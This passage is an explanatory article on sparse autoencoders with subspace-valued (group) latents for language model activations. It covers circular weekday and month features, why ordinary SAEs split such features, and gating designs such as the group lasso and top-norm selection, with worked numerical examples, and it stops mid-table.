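# Sparse autoencoders whose latents are subspaces, applied to language model activations

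## What is a subspace-valued latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, often a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can label. In the standard design, each part is one direction in the larger network's activation space, with one number for its strength. Several designs published in 2026 replace the single direction with a subspace, such as a plane or a space of three to six dimensions, which the autoencoder switches on or off as a whole. Each part's value is then a point in its subspace, so it can represent both whether something is present and what form it takes.

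### Activations and the standard sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Both models are transformers, in which each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which presents a collection of open SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. An error in rebuilding it therefore tends to damage the model's predictions more than an equal relative error in one layer's output.

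The individual entries of an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that this is due to superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active on any one token. If the hypothesis holds, there should be a large dictionary of directions in which a few are enough to rebuild any one activation. An SAE is a way to learn that dictionary.

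It has two halves. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes a code $a(x)$ with $m$ entries, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(x)\,d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction for entry $j$. The code is much longer than the activation. For example, an SAE for Mistral 7B might have 65,536 entries for 4,096 dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues call a learned unit a latent and reserve the word feature for a concept the model itself may represent, because the two may not match one to one.

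In the earlier versions $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The sum is a substitute for the number of nonzero coefficients, which can't be minimised by gradient descent because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every direction at unit length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

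The L1 penalty pulls every positive coefficient towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and using a TopK function for $\sigma$, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$.

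A single number on a single direction is enough to represent many features. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied fires mostly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream lowered the prediction of the letter "s" the most, and "s" usually follows an apostrophe in English. An apostrophe is either present or absent, so a latent with a strength but no other content represents it well.

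### Weekdays on a circle

A day of the week is a weekday name and also a particular one of seven, with neighbours on either side and no natural first or last. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models represent some features in multiple dimensions that no change of axes could separate. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, would never occur together. Points on a circle are irreducible, because the horizontal coordinate always constrains the vertical one and neither can be switched off by itself.

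To look for such features, Engels and colleagues took ordinary SAEs that were already trained and sorted their latents afterwards:

1. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, on the reasoning that several latents serving one feature should point roughly the same way.
2. For each cluster they rebuilt the activations using only the latents in that cluster, and ignored the tokens on which none of them fired.
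3. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and inspected the resulting pictures for circles and other shapes.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" split roughly 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. Manual inspection of about 500 clusters found three that contained circles, one of weekdays, one of months and one of the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000. On layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a simpler method produced about 2,700 clusters, and inspecting around 2,000 of them turned up circles of weekdays and months again. The gaps in the Mistral circles also held related terms in sensible places, such as "winter" between December and January. In most of these plots, the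 circle lay in the second and third principal components. The first tracked a sort of intensity, which also set the radius, so the paper suggests that a cone describes the whole shape better than a circle.

They also found circles in Llama 3 8B by running PCA directly on the model's activations for prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", without using an SAE. They did the same for Mistral 7B.

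Engels and colleagues also used those prompts to test whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved a prompt's point on the circle to the position of a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day or month. The intervention also worked on the plane found by SAE clustering. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it made the model's raw output score for the substituted answer 2.01 higher on average than its score for the original, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so the presence of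 a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the day and month rings again at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and moving an activation around the ring changed which day or month the model predicted. Multidimensional structure also appears outside calendar words. *Talking Heads* found that layers in two language models pass some information through low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. It is much less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues examined about 2,500 clusters in two models and found five clear circles. They were unsure whether they found so few because the clustering was too weak, because other features had more than two dimensions and were hard to recognise, or because few exist.

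### From a direction to a group

The clustering method recovers a circle after an ordinary SAE has split it into pieces. Newer designs instead have the autoencoder learn the circle's plane as a single unit. Dalili and Mahdavi call their design SASA. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related family on vision models, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Both have the same basic structure.

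The dictionary consists of $K$ groups, and each group $g$ has $r$ directions, the columns of a matrix $D_g$. The number $r$ is the group width. Processing one activation takes three steps. First the encoder gives every group a vector of $r$ coefficients:

$$p_g(x) = E_g\,x, \qquad E_g \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

Then a gate measures the length of each vector, the group norm $\|p_g(x)\|_2$, and keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms. (A threshold on the norm can do a similar job.) A group that survives passes on all $r$ of its coefficients unchanged, so that $a_g(x) = p_g(x)$, and for every other group $a_g(x) = 0$. Last, the decoder adds up what the surviving groups supply:

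$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{K} D_g\,a_g(x)$$

Group $g$ contributes $D_g\,a_g(x)$, a vector in the same space as the activation. Some versions also add a bias, as the standard SAE does, but the formulas here omit it. In the main GPT-2 experiment of Dalili and Mahdavi, $K$ is 4,096, $r$ is 6 and $s$ is 20, which gives 24,576 directions and 120 active scalars on each token. At $r = 1$ the design is a TopK autoencoder, except that its coefficients may be negative.

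The coefficients in a group are deliberately allowed to be negative because their signs help specify where in the subspace a point lies. A standard latent represents only the presence of a feature, so restricting it to a nonnegative coefficient does no harm. Fel and colleagues point out that applying a ReLU to each coefficient would confine the group to a cone. In two dimensions, this cone is a quarter of the plane and would exclude most of a circle around the origin.

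The architecture assumes that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from its own low-dimensional region. To reconstruct it, the autoencoder must identify which regions are involved and where the point lies in each one. Only the choice of regions should be sparse. Once a region's group is active, there is no reason to want most of its coordinates to be zero, so the gate penalizes active groups and lets the coefficients within them vary freely.

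Sparsity over groups is much older than language models. Statisticians have used the group lasso, which keeps or discards whole sets of coefficients together, since 2006. In 2000, independent subspace analysis learned features from natural images that were subspaces instead of single directions.

### A weekday group by hand

Suppose an activation has six entries and the autoencoder has three groups ($K = 3$) of width two ($r = 2$), of which the gate keeps two ($s = 2$). For simplicity, the first group reads and writes entries one and two, the second three and four, and the third five and six. A real dictionary has too many groups to keep them separate like this, so its subspaces overlap.

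The first group is the weekday group. Monday sits at an angle of 0°, and each following day is a seventh of a turn further on, about 51.4°. Wednesday is therefore at 102.9°. On a token "Wednesday" the model's activation is

$$x = (-0.445,\; 1.950,\; 1.2,\; 0.5,\; 0.1,\; -0.2)$$

| Group | Coefficients | Group norm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weekday) | (−0.445, 1.950) | 2.00 | yes |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.30 | yes |
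| 3 | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.22 | no |

The gate drops group 3, and the decoder adds the contributions of the other two to give the reconstruction $(-0.445, 1.950, 1.2, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$, all of it from group 3.

The weekday group's norm of 2.00 indicates that a weekday is present. The angle of its coefficient vector, 102.9°, is two steps on from Monday and identifies the day as Wednesday. On "Saturday", five steps from Monday at 257.1°, the coefficients would be $(-0.445, -1.950)$, with the same norm and the same first coefficient. The first coefficient alone therefore could not distinguish Wednesday from Saturday. It would be large and positive on Monday, smaller but still positive on Tuesday and Sunday, and negative on the other four days. On a word like "table", both coefficients would be close to zero and other groups would be selected instead.

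The example simplifies the real shape. Engels and colleagues suggest that the weekday shape is a cone, which would take up three dimensions. A group of width two could then hold the ring or part of the intensity, but not the whole cone.

### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

Placing Monday at 0° was arbitrary. If we rotate all the weekday coefficients by 45°, Wednesday becomes $(-1.693, 1.064)$. If we also rotate the two decoder directions to match, so that their first two entries are $(0.707, -0.707)$ and $(0.707, 0.707)$, the contribution is again $(-0.445, 1.950)$, up to rounding. The norm is still 2.00, so the gating decision doesn't change.

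This holds for any group width. Take an $r \times r$ matrix $Q$ that rotates or reflects, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, and replace $E_g$ with $QE_g$ and $D_g$ with $D_gQ^\top$. The contribution becomes

$$D_g Q^\top Q\,a_g(x) = D_g\,a_g(x)$$

and the norm $\|Q\,a_g(x)\|_2$ equals $\|a_g(x)\|_2$. Every activation gets the same active groups and the same reconstruction as before, so the reconstruction loss has no way to prefer one basis over another, and which one a training run ends with is an accident. Stretching the coordinates is another matter. One can undo a stretch in the decoder, and the contribution survives, but the norm changes, which may push the group above or below its rivals at the gate.

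An L1 penalty on the individual coefficients would remove the freedom to choose any basis for the subspace, because its value depends on the basis. For Wednesday, the penalty would be 2.4 in the first basis and 2.8 in the rotated one, even though the contribution is the same. Fel and colleagues conclude that a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of basis can depend on a group of coefficients only through its norm. On this view the latent is the subspace, not the particular $r$ directions used to span it.

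### How researchers read a group

An ordinary latent has one property to inspect, its strength on each token, while a group has two, and Fel and colleagues give a separate procedure for each.

The norm of a group's coefficients replaces the activation strength of a standard SAE latent, and one can still colour a text by it, token by token, to see where the group is active. This norm equals the length of the group's contribution only if the columns of $D_g$ are perpendicular and of unit length, which only some versions enforce. In the other versions, a group can have large coefficients and still add little to the reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi gate on the norm of the coefficients, but when they test how well a written description predicts a group's activity, they measure that activity by the length of the contribution.

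The position inside the group takes more work to interpret. One collects the group's contributions on all the tokens where it fires and runs PCA on them. The result does not depend on the axes learned in training, because rotating the group's basis leaves the contributions unchanged. The principal components are ordered by how much the contributions vary along them, and plotting the contributions along the first two or three shows the shape they form. For the weekday group, that would be seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon.

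PCA finds axes but doesn't label them. If the seven days are equally common and equally strong, the heptagon they form varies by the same amount in every direction of its plane, so PCA can find the plane but can't determine where the circle starts or which way it runs. A person still has to colour the points by token to see that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. The circle also may not be visible in the first two components. In the clusters from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the first component usually held the intensity, so a plot of components one and two would have shown the circle edge-on.

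## Why would an ordinary sparse autoencoder split a circle into many latents?

Two perpendicular directions span a plane, so an autoencoder could rebuild every point on the weekday circle from two signed coefficients. Ordinary SAEs tend to use many latents instead, each covering part of the circle, a pattern called feature splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons. First, if a feature has fewer active latents than dimensions, the SAE needs many directions to keep the error low. Second, the L1 penalty favors extra directions even when active latents are plentiful.

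### Too few active directions

Suppose a feature's values lie in a subspace of dimension $q$, all at distance $t$ from the origin. For a circle, $q$ is 2 and $t$ is the radius. The dictionary has $N$ directions for this feature, can use at most $k$ of them at once, and must reconstruct every value to within an error of $\varepsilon$.

Take the circle with $k = 1$. One direction with a signed coefficient can produce any point on one line through the centre. The closest it gets to a point on the circle is that point's projection onto the line, which misses by $t\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the point and the line. If we space $N$ lines evenly, the worst points sit halfway between two neighbours, at $90°/N$ from each:

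$$\varepsilon = t\,\sin\!\left(\frac{90°}{N}\right)$$

Sixteen lines keep the worst error just under 10% of the radius, and 32 keep it just under 5%. If coefficients can't be negative, as in most SAEs, the number of directions needed roughly doubles, because each direction then covers only half a line. If two directions can be active at once, two perpendicular ones rebuild the circle exactly, and so do three spaced 120° apart if the coefficients must be nonnegative.

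For any $k$ smaller than $q$, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that

$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points on the sphere of radius $t$ that lie within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band, whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{q-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ directions out of $N$, so there are at most that many bands, and together they must cover the feature's values. $N^k$ therefore has to grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{q-k}$, and the $k$-th root gives the bound.

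For a six-dimensional feature with one active direction, the exponent is 5, so halving the error takes at least 32 times as many directions once the error is small. The factor falls to 4 with two active directions and 2 with three. When $k$ is 6 or more, a basis of six directions gives zero error and the argument no longer applies.

The proof also assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere. If the seven weekdays sat at seven exact points, they would not fill a patch. Seven directions, one per day, would reconstruct them perfectly with $k = 1$, so splitting would stop at seven latents. The bound therefore fits features that vary continuously, such as colour, better than features with a few discrete values.

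Dalili and Mahdavi checked the $k=1$ case on 726 temporal components that an SAE had reconstructed from GPT-2 activations. Ten principal components explained 90% of their variance. When they approximated each temporal component by the best of $N$ decoder directions, the worst relative error fell slowly as $N$ grew, roughly as the theory suggests. This check is loose because they fitted the height of the theoretical curve to the data.

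The bound also extends to activations that contain several features and noise, but that version assumes that fewer than $q$ directions are active in the whole activation. SAEs for language models usually keep dozens or hundreds of latents active per token, so this assumption will seldom hold. All the features on a token share one sparsity budget, so whether the weekday circle gets one latent or two depends on which other features are present.

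### How the L1 penalty rewards a diagonal

The second explanation doesn't need a shortage. Let $x = (x_1, x_2)$ be a point on the circle and let the dictionary contain the two basis directions. With the reconstruction error halved for convenience, the loss splits into one problem per coordinate:

$$\tfrac12 (x_j - a_j)^2 + \lambda |a_j|$$

If $x_j$ is larger than $\lambda$, setting the derivative to zero gives $a_j = x_j - \lambda$, so the penalty shrinks the coefficient by $\lambda$. When both coordinates exceed $\lambda$, the reconstruction falls short of $x$ by $(\lambda, \lambda)$, which points along the diagonal regardless of the angle of $x$.

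Now add the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which lies in the plane that the basis already spans. Leave the other two coefficients alone and give the new direction a small coefficient $c$. Its overlap with the leftover is $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, so the loss changes by

$$-\sqrt2\,\lambda c + \tfrac12 c^2 + \lambda c \;=\; \tfrac12 c^2 - (\sqrt2 - 1)\lambda c$$

which is negative for small positive $c$. The best choice is $c = (\sqrt2-1)\lambda$, and the loss falls by about $0.086\lambda^2$. Adjusting all three coefficients saves much more. At the 45° point of a circle of radius 2, with $\lambda = 0.2$, the basis alone gives a loss of 0.526, while the diagonal alone gives 0.380. The basis needs two coefficients of about 1.2 to get there and the diagonal needs one of 1.8, and the L1 penalty depends on their sum.

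Dalili and Mahdavi show that the same holds for any direction in the subspace that isn't already a basis direction, as long as $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt q$. If the dictionary contains the basis and its spare latents are copies of basis directions, rotating one copy towards the diagonal by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, so this dictionary isn't a local minimum.

The incentive to add more directions fades quickly on a circle. When $\lambda$ is small, the loss is nearly all penalty, and the penalty can't fall below $\lambda t$, its value when a direction lines up exactly with the point. Averaged around the circle, the penalty exceeds this minimum by 27% with two signed directions, 5.5% with four, 1.3% with eight and 0.3% with sixteen.

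Published SAEs trained with the L1 penalty show moderate redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and a Mistral 7B SAE, then divided the size of each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. The lenient 80% cut-off raises these ratios because fewer components are needed to reach it.

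The derivation assumes the best possible coefficients for each input, which a trained encoder only approximates. It also does not cover TopK training, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. Without the penalty there is no shrinkage, and so no leftover error for extra latents to reduce. If two latents are available for the circle on every token, a basis already reconstructs it perfectly.

### Cutting the budget in a controlled test

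To test how TopK SAEs behave under a tighter budget, Dalili and Mahdavi built artificial activation vectors with 768 entries. Each vector was the sum of four features and a little noise, with the features drawn from a pool of 256 that had between 1 and 16 dimensions each. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on these vectors and counted how many latents supplied 90% of the total squared contribution inside each feature's subspace.

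| Feature dimension | Latents used, 64 active scalars | Latents used, 32 active scalars | Variance explained, 64 | Variance explained, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

With 64 active scalars, the SAE used about two latents per dimension for every feature. A plain basis needs that many when coefficients can't be negative, because each axis needs one latent for each direction, so there is little sign of tiling here.

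Cutting the budget to 32 broke up only the 16-dimensional features. The cut left an average of eight active scalars per feature, which is also too few for a 12-dimensional feature, but the 12-dimensional features were almost unchanged. TopK sets no quota per feature, so some features can keep all the latents they need while others get too few. The covering bound assumes a fixed quota, so it can't be used to predict which features will get too few.

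The figure of 646.8 probably overstates the tiling. The extra latents did not improve accuracy, as the SAE now explained less than half the variance in those subspaces. When a feature's own latents explain so little of the variance, latents that serve other features and contribute only incidentally can make up a good part of the count.

### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) names the different ways an SAE can represent a feature like this. In the paper, a "manifold" is a smooth curve or surface inside a low-dimensional subspace, such as a circle in a plane.

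| Regime | Latents serving a feature of dimension $q$ | Active on any one value |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | about $q$ | all of them |
| Shattering | many more than $q$ | one or a few, and different ones in each region |
| Dilution | many more than $q$ | a redundant subset that changes gradually along the manifold |

To tell the regimes apart, they fit an Ising model, from physics, to the record of which latents fire on which tokens. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Among a feature's latents, the couplings are mostly positive under compact capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

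Bhalla and colleagues also prove that compact capture can happen when the dictionary contains $q$ directions that span the feature's subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2q-1)$. For a circle, $q = 2$ and the limit is 1/3, so directions must be more than 70° apart, and three lines in a plane cannot all be that far apart. The theorem therefore assumes a dictionary that has not tiled the circle, and the L1 argument is a reason why training may not produce such a dictionary.

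Allowing more active latents does not guarantee that an SAE captures a manifold compactly. In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 manifolds, four at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with between 3 and 25 active latents. With few active latents, the SAEs shattered the manifolds. With many, redundant latents fired on each point, which caused dilution. At intermediate numbers, a small set of latents spanned each manifold, though the best number depended on the measure. The score for compact capture peaked near 4 active latents, while the couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly at around 8 to 16.

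They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on features such as weekdays, years, colours and temperature. For each feature, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the feature's dimension, which they interpreted as dilution. For years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years ten apart, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

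Taken strictly, neither of Dalili and Mahdavi's arguments predicts this result. Only one of the five kinds of autoencoder uses the L1 penalty, and the other four keep 64 to 256 latents active on a token, far more than the dimension of a weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues point to the objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction but not using the same latents across a whole manifold. Under that objective, a redundant set of latents that together cover the manifold can do as well as a basis for it.

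Bhalla and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on Engels and colleagues' clustering of latents by cosine similarity. Latents that represent the same circle can have low cosine similarity. If a few latents capture the whole circle, they may be perpendicular, and if many latents each cover part of it, those on opposite sides point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the top three latents for each of three features. Cosine similarity failed to group the latents by feature, while the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together grouped them cleanly. The test covered only nine latents, but if the pattern is general, Engels and colleagues may have found so few circles partly because their clustering missed some.

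### Whether tiling crowds out rarer features

Tiling a common circle also uses latents that could have represented other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

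They then modeled training as dividing $N$ latents among features. The $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and a feature that has $n$ latents contributes a loss of $n^{-\beta}$ whenever it occurs. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If $\beta$ is smaller, the reduction in loss from adding another latent to a common manifold shrinks more slowly than the reduction from representing the next rare feature, so the SAE finds fewer features per latent as it grows. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and every other feature needed a single latent. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

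The effect depends heavily on the manifold's shape. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. The encoder is a likely reason. A ReLU latent fires when the activation's projection onto its encoder direction passes a threshold, and on a circle of fixed radius the points that pass form an arc. If the radius varies, a distant point at a wide angle to the encoder direction can pass the same threshold as a near point aligned with it, so the latent no longer corresponds to a particular range of angles. The weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in radius, which may limit tiling in real models. Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know how common a language model's features are or what shapes they take.

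## How does the autoencoder decide which subspaces are active?

On any one token the encoder gives nearly every group a coefficient vector that is small but not exactly zero, and the gate has to turn almost all of them into zeros. The natural objective charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active group:

$$\min_{a}\;\; \tfrac12\,\Big\|x - \sum_{g} D_g a_g\Big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\cdot\#\{g : a_g \neq 0\}$$

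Nobody can reliably find the best set of active groups at a realistic size. There are about $7\times10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 groups out of 4,096. Fel and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so every practical gate approximates the exact solution.

### A penalty on the sum of group norms

The group lasso replaces the count with the total length of the coefficient vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g=1}^{K} \|a_g(x)\|_2$$

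At $r=1$ this is the ordinary L1 penalty. With wider groups, the penalty on two nonzero coefficients is smaller if they share a group. For example, coefficients of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they share a group and 7 if they don't. Adding a small coefficient to an already active group barely increases the penalty. A coefficient of 0.1 raises the norm of a group that holds (5, 0) by 0.001, but raises the norm of an empty group by 0.1. The penalty therefore favours a few groups with many nonzero coefficients in each.

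The matching gate is a soft threshold. Suppose a group's directions are perpendicular, of unit length, and don't overlap with any other group. Its best coefficients then minimise $\tfrac12\|p_g-a_g\|^2+\theta\|a_g\|$. For any given length, the vector closest to $p_g$ points the same way as $p_g$, so only the length is left to choose. The best length is $\|p_g\|-\theta$, or zero if that is negative:

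$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(p_g) = \max\!\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\|p_g\|_2},\,0\Big)\,p_g$$

Suppose the threshold is 2. A group with coefficients (3, 4) has norm 5, so its coefficients are multiplied by $1-2/5=0.6$, giving (1.8, 2.4), which has norm 3. A group with coefficients (1, 1.5) has norm 1.80, which is below the threshold, so its coefficients are set to zero.

The output points in the same direction as the input, which preserves the position on a circle that the direction encodes. Subtracting 2 from each coefficient of (3, 4) would give (1, 2) and turn the vector by about 10°, a fifth of the way to the next weekday.

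Fel and colleagues use both parts in their Group Lasso featurizer, one of three designs they tested. The sum of norms goes into the loss, and the encoder applies the soft threshold with a separate learned $\theta_g$ for each group. Gradient descent can train $\theta_g$ because a small increase in it shortens every surviving vector by the same amount, so the output changes smoothly. The reconstruction error generally pushes the threshold down, while the penalty pushes it up. The number of active groups depends on how training goes, so they switched the penalty on only when that number exceeded a target. This controlled sparsity better than tuning $\lambda$ alone.

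The drawback is shrinkage. A threshold of 0.2 reduces a weekday circle of radius 2 to 1.8, and a weekday token at radius 1 to 0.8. The decoder could undo this by scaling if every weekday token had the same radius, but here the first radius needs a factor of 1.11 and the second needs 1.25.

Ordinary SAEs trained with an L1 penalty have the same problem. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues showed that these SAEs' reconstructions were systematically too short, and that the bias grew with $\lambda$. Rescaling the coefficients afterwards may not be enough, because the penalty can also have made the encoder and decoder directions worse.

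Soon after the clustering paper, Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tried to build an SAE that would find circles directly, but it failed in a different way. Engels's account, *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, describes a test on artificial data that combined 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, with about 16 present in each point. They used the sum of group norms with groups of width two, and each group learned two copies of the same direction.

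The penalty is lower when a group contains duplicate directions. A coefficient $c$ on one direction adds a penalty of $c$. If the group has two copies of that direction, each with coefficient $c/2$, the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is $c/\sqrt2$, about 29% less. The researchers added a loss term that penalizes positive dot products between directions in the same group, which made the directions perpendicular. Several groups still shared each plane, and the researchers never really solved that problem.

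The penalty also does little to move directions between groups. The penalty is lower when two latents that fire together share a group, but if they start in different groups, no small change to either one brings them together. The researchers trained an SAE on artificial data, shuffled the learned vectors among the groups and resumed training, but the SAE could not rearrange them into the correct groups.

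### Keeping the largest norms

The SASA design of Dalili and Mahdavi and the other two designs from Fel and colleagues drop the group penalty and rank the groups instead:

$$a_g(x) = \begin{cases} p_g(x) & \text{if } \|p_g(x)\|_2 \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the closest code to the encoder's output among all codes with at most $s$ active groups. A group with coefficients (3, 4) is either kept unchanged or set to zero, so there is no shrinkage. As in a TopK SAE, the loss needs no sparsity term. SASA still includes a penalty, but it limits how many dimensions a group uses rather than how many groups are active.

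Scaling up a group's coefficients and shrinking its decoder to match would still move it up the ranking, and each design limits this differently. In Fel and colleagues' Vanilla design, where the encoder and decoder are separate matrices, the squared entries of each $D_g$ sum to at most 1. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) rescales every decoder direction to unit length after each update.

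The strictest version is the Grassmannian design of Fel and colleagues. Each group's directions must be perpendicular and have unit length. The encoder is the transposed decoder multiplied by a single learned scale $\gamma$ for the whole dictionary, so $p_g = \gamma D_g^\top x$. The group norm is then $\gamma$ times the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace, so the gate opens the $s$ subspaces onto which $x$ has the longest projections.

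Ranking all groups at once has a weakness when groups overlap. If two groups cover the same plane, the activation's projection onto each is equally long. When that projection is long enough, both groups are selected, taking two of the $s$ places and adding the same contribution twice. Block orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method from signal processing, avoids this by choosing one group, subtracting its contribution and ranking the remaining groups against the residual. It needs several rounds per token, while the autoencoders here choose all their groups in a single pass. An encoder whose weights are not tied to the decoder can reduce the double counting by learning to compute different coefficients for the two groups, but the gate does not require this.

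Groups that never reach the top $s$ contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives them no gradient and they can't improve. Fel and colleagues add a loss that trains the next $s$ groups in the ranking to reconstruct the error left by the selected groups.

The ranking also doesn't ensure that one group represents one whole feature. Chang and Krutsylo address this in a vision model, using images in which people have labeled the objects. For each object category, a small classifier uses the norm of one chosen group to predict whether an image patch shows that object. Training on the classifier's error changes the encoder, and therefore the norms that the gate ranks, but the gate alone still selects the groups, by the same rule. A similar method for language would need labeled tokens.

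### Sharing the budget across tokens

A fixed $s$ gives every token the same number of active groups, however many features the token contains. A batch-level gate instead keeps the $sB$ largest norms across all $B$ tokens in a batch, so the number of active groups can vary from token to token.

Suppose $s=2$ and the batch has two tokens, the first with group norms of 5, 4 and 3 and the second with group norms of 2, 1 and 0.5. Ranking the groups separately for each token keeps 5, 4, 2 and 1. Ranking all six groups together keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three groups and the second gets one. If the groups are perpendicular, the squared error from the dropped groups falls from 9.25 to 1.25.

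The drawback is that a token's active groups now depend on the other tokens in its batch, and a token whose norms are all small may have no active groups. Analysing a single token after training requires a fixed cut-off on the norm instead, which can be set from the smallest norms the gate kept in training.

The cut-off can also be a learned value for each group, without any ranking:

$$a_g(x) = \begin{cases} p_g(x) & \text{if } \|p_g(x)\|_2 > \theta_g\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

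The group version of JumpReLU, an activation function for ordinary SAEs, leaves a group's coefficients unchanged if their norm exceeds a threshold $\theta_g$ and sets them to zero otherwise. With $\theta_g=2$, coefficients (3, 4) stay (3, 4), whereas the soft threshold would return (1.8, 2.4). A common feature can have a low threshold and a noisy one a high threshold, and the number of active groups can vary by token. Training is difficult because a small change in $\theta_g$ doesn't alter the output unless a group's norm is exactly at the threshold. It therefore needs an approximate gradient for the threshold, as well as a penalty that keeps groups inactive.

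### Why the coefficients keep their signs

None of the formulas above applies a ReLU to the coefficients, since that would confine a group to a cone. With Monday at 0° on a circle of radius 2, a ReLU on each coefficient does the following:

| Day | Coefficients | After a ReLU |
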